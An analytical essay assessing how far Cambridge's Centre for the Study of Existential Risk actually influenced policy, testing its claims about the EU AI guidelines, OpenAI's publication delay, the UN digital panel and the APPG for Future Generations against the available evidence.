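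The official British definition, used in the national research assessment, is looser. It counts any "effect on, change or benefit to" public policy, society and several other things beyond academia as impact, according to UKRI (2023). CSER's own guide to policy work, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, is looser still. It lists a researcher's new skills as one possible indicator of policy impact, along with a new bill in Parliament. By that standard, almost any meeting has an impact. But its checklist also includes the question of what would have happened without the researchers' engagement, which is the right test of influence.

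### How CSER reaches policymakers

Written evidence is the easiest channel to check because the text is usually public. In the winter of 2018–19, CSER's researchers advised a United Nations panel, a European Union expert group and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. Between May and September 2020, CSER published four more submissions and two policy briefs, on subjects including the risk of buying AI defence systems too early and a proposed British research funding agency.

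Briefings leave less evidence. CSER's researchers advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was then the UK's national advisory body on AI, and regularly met senior civil servants through a Cambridge fellowship programme. The reports mention these contacts but seldom describe the advice given.

In May 2018, a team from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre led the track on trust in AI, one of four at the United Nations' AI for Good Summit. CSER wrote that this had "helped set the agenda for the next year". Its researchers also attended negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons and the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. Leading a track gives more control over what people discuss than attending a negotiation, which may give none.

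CSER also works with companies and investors to influence decisions outside government. Shahar Avin contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups from Digital Catapult, a government-funded innovation centre, on the theory that companies are easier to influence when they are young. In autumn 2021, ahead of the COP26 climate conference, CSER and Jesus College, Cambridge, hosted a summit of "universal owners", investors so large that they hold a share of almost the whole economy and can't escape a global catastrophe by choosing different companies. The summit led to the Cambridge Principles, guidelines for such investors. CSER described the participants as responsible for billions of dollars, but its published highlights include no example of an investor changing its holdings or voting.

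Rios Rojas and colleagues list 51 organisations that CSER had worked with. UK government and political bodies make up 23%, civil society another 23%, international organisations 20%, industry 18% and foreign governments 16%. Each organisation counts once, however much CSER did with it.

Their guide, which probably dates from 2021, draws on a survey of nine CSER researchers, interviews and a focus group of 26. It includes six case studies:

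- **Evidence on AI for the House of Lords.** Researchers answered an open call, wrote the paper together in a shared online document and assigned follow-up questions by expertise.
- **A parliamentary bill.** They wrote a briefing paper, recruited allies in Parliament and found campaigning and fundraising support before drafting the bill.
- **Foresight for international organisations.** They reviewed methods for anticipating future problems, designed a system with the organisation's staff and coached them through its first use.
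- **A parliamentary group.** They needed ten members of Parliament to sign up.
- **Advice to the Cabinet Office.** They prepared recommendations with an organisation that connects researchers to officials, then kept to a script in the meeting.
- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** They identified a weakness in the negotiations, held a workshop with the people involved and submitted a report on it.

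These are useful as instructions, but the guide includes them because they succeeded, so they can't show how often the methods work. The guide also acknowledges that policymakers sometimes never use the advice, and that effects can be difficult to track or claim credit for.

### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

Much of CSER's engagement on AI in 2018 was about one report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report examined how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI over the following five years. It came out of a workshop that CSER organised with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it has 26 authors from many institutions.

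*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning it can serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security. A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

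The report also suggested exploring specific measures, including red teaming, in which security experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. Future of Life Institute (2018) cited one of the report's scenarios, in which someone turns a cleaning robot into an untraceable bomb, as a reason to consider registering robots.

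Avin presented the report to the UK Cabinet Office, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and the Dutch Embassy. He also presented it at a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute workshop on machine learning and nuclear stability.

There is also evidence of uptake. The University of Cambridge's REF2021 case study on CSER's impact pointed to citations of the report by the House of Lords committee on AI and by a US public-private programme on security. Both citations are footnotes, which show that the people writing for these bodies knew the report and thought it worth citing, but not that it changed their conclusions.

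The university's claim of influence concerns OpenAI, which delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019. According to the case study, this was "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" and changed behaviour across the AI community. The decision did match the recommendation, but Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, worked at OpenAI when it came out, so the company was partly following advice that its own staff had helped to write. The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, a coalition that worked with CSER on publication norms, and not from anyone at OpenAI. CSER may well have helped to make the idea respectable, but calling it CSER's recommendation gives the centre too much credit.

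### Four claims from the reports

**The UN digital cooperation panel.** In spring 2019 CSER reported that the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation had received more than 150 submissions and chosen five to highlight at a "virtual town hall", including CSER's advice on governing AI. The total is roughly consistent with the Internet Governance Forum's *The Panel's Engagement*, according to which the panel received 167 written submissions and held ten town hall meetings. That account does not list the submissions the panel highlighted, so CSER's report is the only source for the claim that its advice was one of the five.

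If the report of the selection is correct, the selection is a form of uptake, since someone at the panel thought the advice deserved a wider audience. CSER fairly claimed only that the advice "may influence" policymakers. It named four contributors and mentioned colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, but *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, has seven authors, so any credit would have to be shared.

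CSER made a bolder claim about its comments on the EU's draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, writing that they "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe". The claim is easier to test because the draft, the comments and the final version are all public.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed ten requirements in December 2018, with robustness and safety as separate items. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield wrote that these two "work best as stand-alone requirements". They also suggested 15 further methods, mostly from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, including red teaming and protection for whistleblowers.

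The final version combines robustness and safety in one of its seven requirements, "technical robustness and safety". On the most natural reading, this is the opposite of what CSER's researchers had advised, though they may only have meant that the two should stay separate from the other requirements. The final version matches their advice better on red teaming. The draft's passage on testing suggested adversarial tests and "bounty hunting", but the final guidelines explicitly mention red teams.

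Even so, that addition is hard to trace to CSER. Red teaming was already common in cybersecurity, and the draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) records that the expert group also revised its text after meetings with member states. CSER's comments may have contributed to one small change. Its claim about behaviour across Europe has no support. CSER made that claim within about six weeks of the guidelines' publication on 8 April 2019, before organisations began piloting the accompanying assessment list on 26 June.

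The university later went further, claiming that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI through two written submissions and discussions with the expert group. The only evidence it listed was a copy of CSER's advice, which proves engagement but not influence. The case study does not identify the two submissions. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) could not have influenced the White Paper, because it was a reply submitted in June, four months after the White Paper came out.

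CSER's case that it influenced the *Financial Times* business school rankings rests mostly on timing. Ellen Quigley presented a report on business school rankings at events in Davos and Shanghai. Four days later, according to CSER, the *Financial Times* announced a "complete review" of its ranking method, and two dozen business leaders signed a letter of support in the newspaper.

The newspaper's editors had probably been discussing a review already, because four days is very little time to read a report and decide to overhaul a ranking. Quigley's work could still have influenced the decision if they had seen it in advance or knew it was coming. CSER quoted nobody from the newspaper on why it acted. The overview of the same CSER report credits the centre with contributing to reviews by "the two leading business school rankers", but the fuller account names only the *Financial Times*.

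**Cambridge's fossil fuel investments.** CSER's first highlight for May to September 2020 was "contributing to Cambridge University's decision to fully divest from fossil fuels". This is the most plausible of the four claims, because CSER's publications for the period include a paper on divestment and Cambridge, and the researchers worked at the university. But students and academics had campaigned for divestment for years, and CSER's summary cites nothing from the university on how much the research influenced the decision. It is reasonable to believe that CSER contributed, but we can't tell from this evidence whether Cambridge would have divested anyway.

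### The parliamentary group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of members of both houses of the UK Parliament who share an interest in a subject. It has no formal powers or public funding. The APPG for Future Generations began in October 2017 to counter short-term thinking in politics. CSER's part in it is probably the centre's best claim to policy influence.

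Accounts differ on how large a part CSER played in founding the APPG for Future Generations. CSER's reports credit Cambridge students whom its researchers mentored. The APPG's impact report for 2020–21 also names students as the founders, with support from CSER, but a page on the group's website says CSER established it. The REF case study, where the university had the most reason to claim credit, says CSER's researchers "created" the group.

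CSER may still have had a real effect. The students were following a recommendation in a paper by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student and CSER affiliate, and two co-authors. CSER also hosted the group's secretariat in its first year. One of the group's coordinators testified for the case study that the group would not exist without CSER's research. This is direct evidence of influence from someone in a position to know. However, the coordinator was not an outsider, as both coordinators were also CSER research affiliates when they worked on a paper about risk management for the group.

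The group's own impact report is more candid about the group's effect than anything in CSER's series. The secretariat spent about £63,500 over 13 months and met 59% of its targets, against a goal of 80%. It did not finish its inquiry into long-term policymaking on time. Membership rose from 80 to 108, but the secretariat signed up only 7.5% of all members of Parliament, short of the 10% it had hoped for.

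It claimed two policy successes. First, it helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, draft a resolution on protecting future generations. The party passed the resolution and put a version of it in its manifesto. The secretariat estimated a 95% chance that this would not have happened without the group's work. Second, the UK government agreed to review its national risk assessment after the secretariat published its paper on risk management. The secretariat gave a lower estimate of 67% for this one, because the government had agreed so easily that it might already have been planning a review.

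These percentages are the secretariat's guesses about its own work, in a report partly meant for funders. A manifesto promise is also not yet a law. But the secretariat did estimate its share of the credit separately from the chance that the change would have happened anyway. For a UN report on future generations, which it had discussed with UN staff, it called its own role "negligible". CSER's reports would be much more informative if they assessed even a few claims this way.

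The same caution applies to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, introduced it in the House of Lords, and the university reported that he credited CSER with making his campaign and the draft bill possible. This supports a claim that CSER influenced a campaign, but the government had declined to support an earlier version of the bill, and the secretariat itself noted that bills of this type rarely become law.

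### Whether the reports should include unproven influence

CSER has good reasons to report engagement without waiting for proof that it worked. Policymaking is slow, many people usually contribute to a decision, and some of the work is confidential. In November 2018 CSER's researchers attended invitation-only meetings on deterrence at Ditchley Park and on biological threats at Wilton Park, and they could hardly have published whose views changed there. Rios Rojas and colleagues add that a conversation with no traceable result can still build knowledge and contacts that are useful later. A centre that reported only proven influence would have very little to report, and outsiders would not know which decisions to investigate.

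The list is not a reliable measure of success, because CSER chooses the examples and has little reason to include advice that had no effect. The policy section of the spring 2019 report has ten entries. CSER claims that advice affected a decision only in the entry on the EU guidelines, and it describes a response to a submission only in the entry on the UN panel. The other eight cover an appointment, meetings, events and further advice, and none mentions a rejection.

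The government appointed Partha Dasgupta, CSER's board chair, to lead its review of the economics of biodiversity. This was an important job, but Dasgupta was already a distinguished economist, and CSER did not suggest that the government chose him because of the centre.

The REF case study has similar weaknesses, although its purpose was to prove impact. Six of its 12 pieces of evidence are testimonials, mostly from people who had worked with CSER, and the university chose who gave them. Testimonials may still be the only way to learn what happened in a private meeting.

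It's also unclear how much CSER knew about its results. The guide recommends adding a "latest status/final outcome" tab to the centre's spreadsheet of policy engagements, so when the guide came out, CSER apparently had no systematic record of what those engagements had led to. The reports may therefore lack failures more because nobody followed up than because CSER concealed them.

### From the pandemic to 2026

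More than a year before COVID-19 reached Britain, CSER's Catherine Rhodes spoke at the parliamentary group's event on whether the UK was ready for a pandemic. In 2020 the centre's policy work covered COVID-19 and public mental health, and how the UK could manage risk better.

By late 2021 CSER was working more closely with some of the bodies it hoped to influence. It wrote a study with the World Health Organization on emerging issues in "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research that others could easily misuse. A joint publication is better evidence of uptake than a submission, because the body being advised has put its name to the work. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained to a House of Lords inquiry how CSER defines and classifies extreme risks. CSER later reported that the inquiry's final report "prominently featured" its work.

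After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the centre became more involved in current events. Paul Ingram, who had long experience in disarmament and had recently joined as an academic programme manager, gave the media analysis of the war. CSER mentioned his contacts in international security, but its highlights for those months describe media work and do not mention advice to any government on Ukraine. They also include work on the UK's national resilience strategy and a second report with the World Health Organization.

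The known reports stop in August 2022, so they don't cover the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The gap is unfortunate because governments were by then discussing catastrophic risks from AI, which CSER had been raising with them for years. The summit can't count as evidence of CSER's influence without a record connecting the two.

In 2026 some of CSER's policy work, such as the Evidence Exchange programme, is about how officials find and use research in general.
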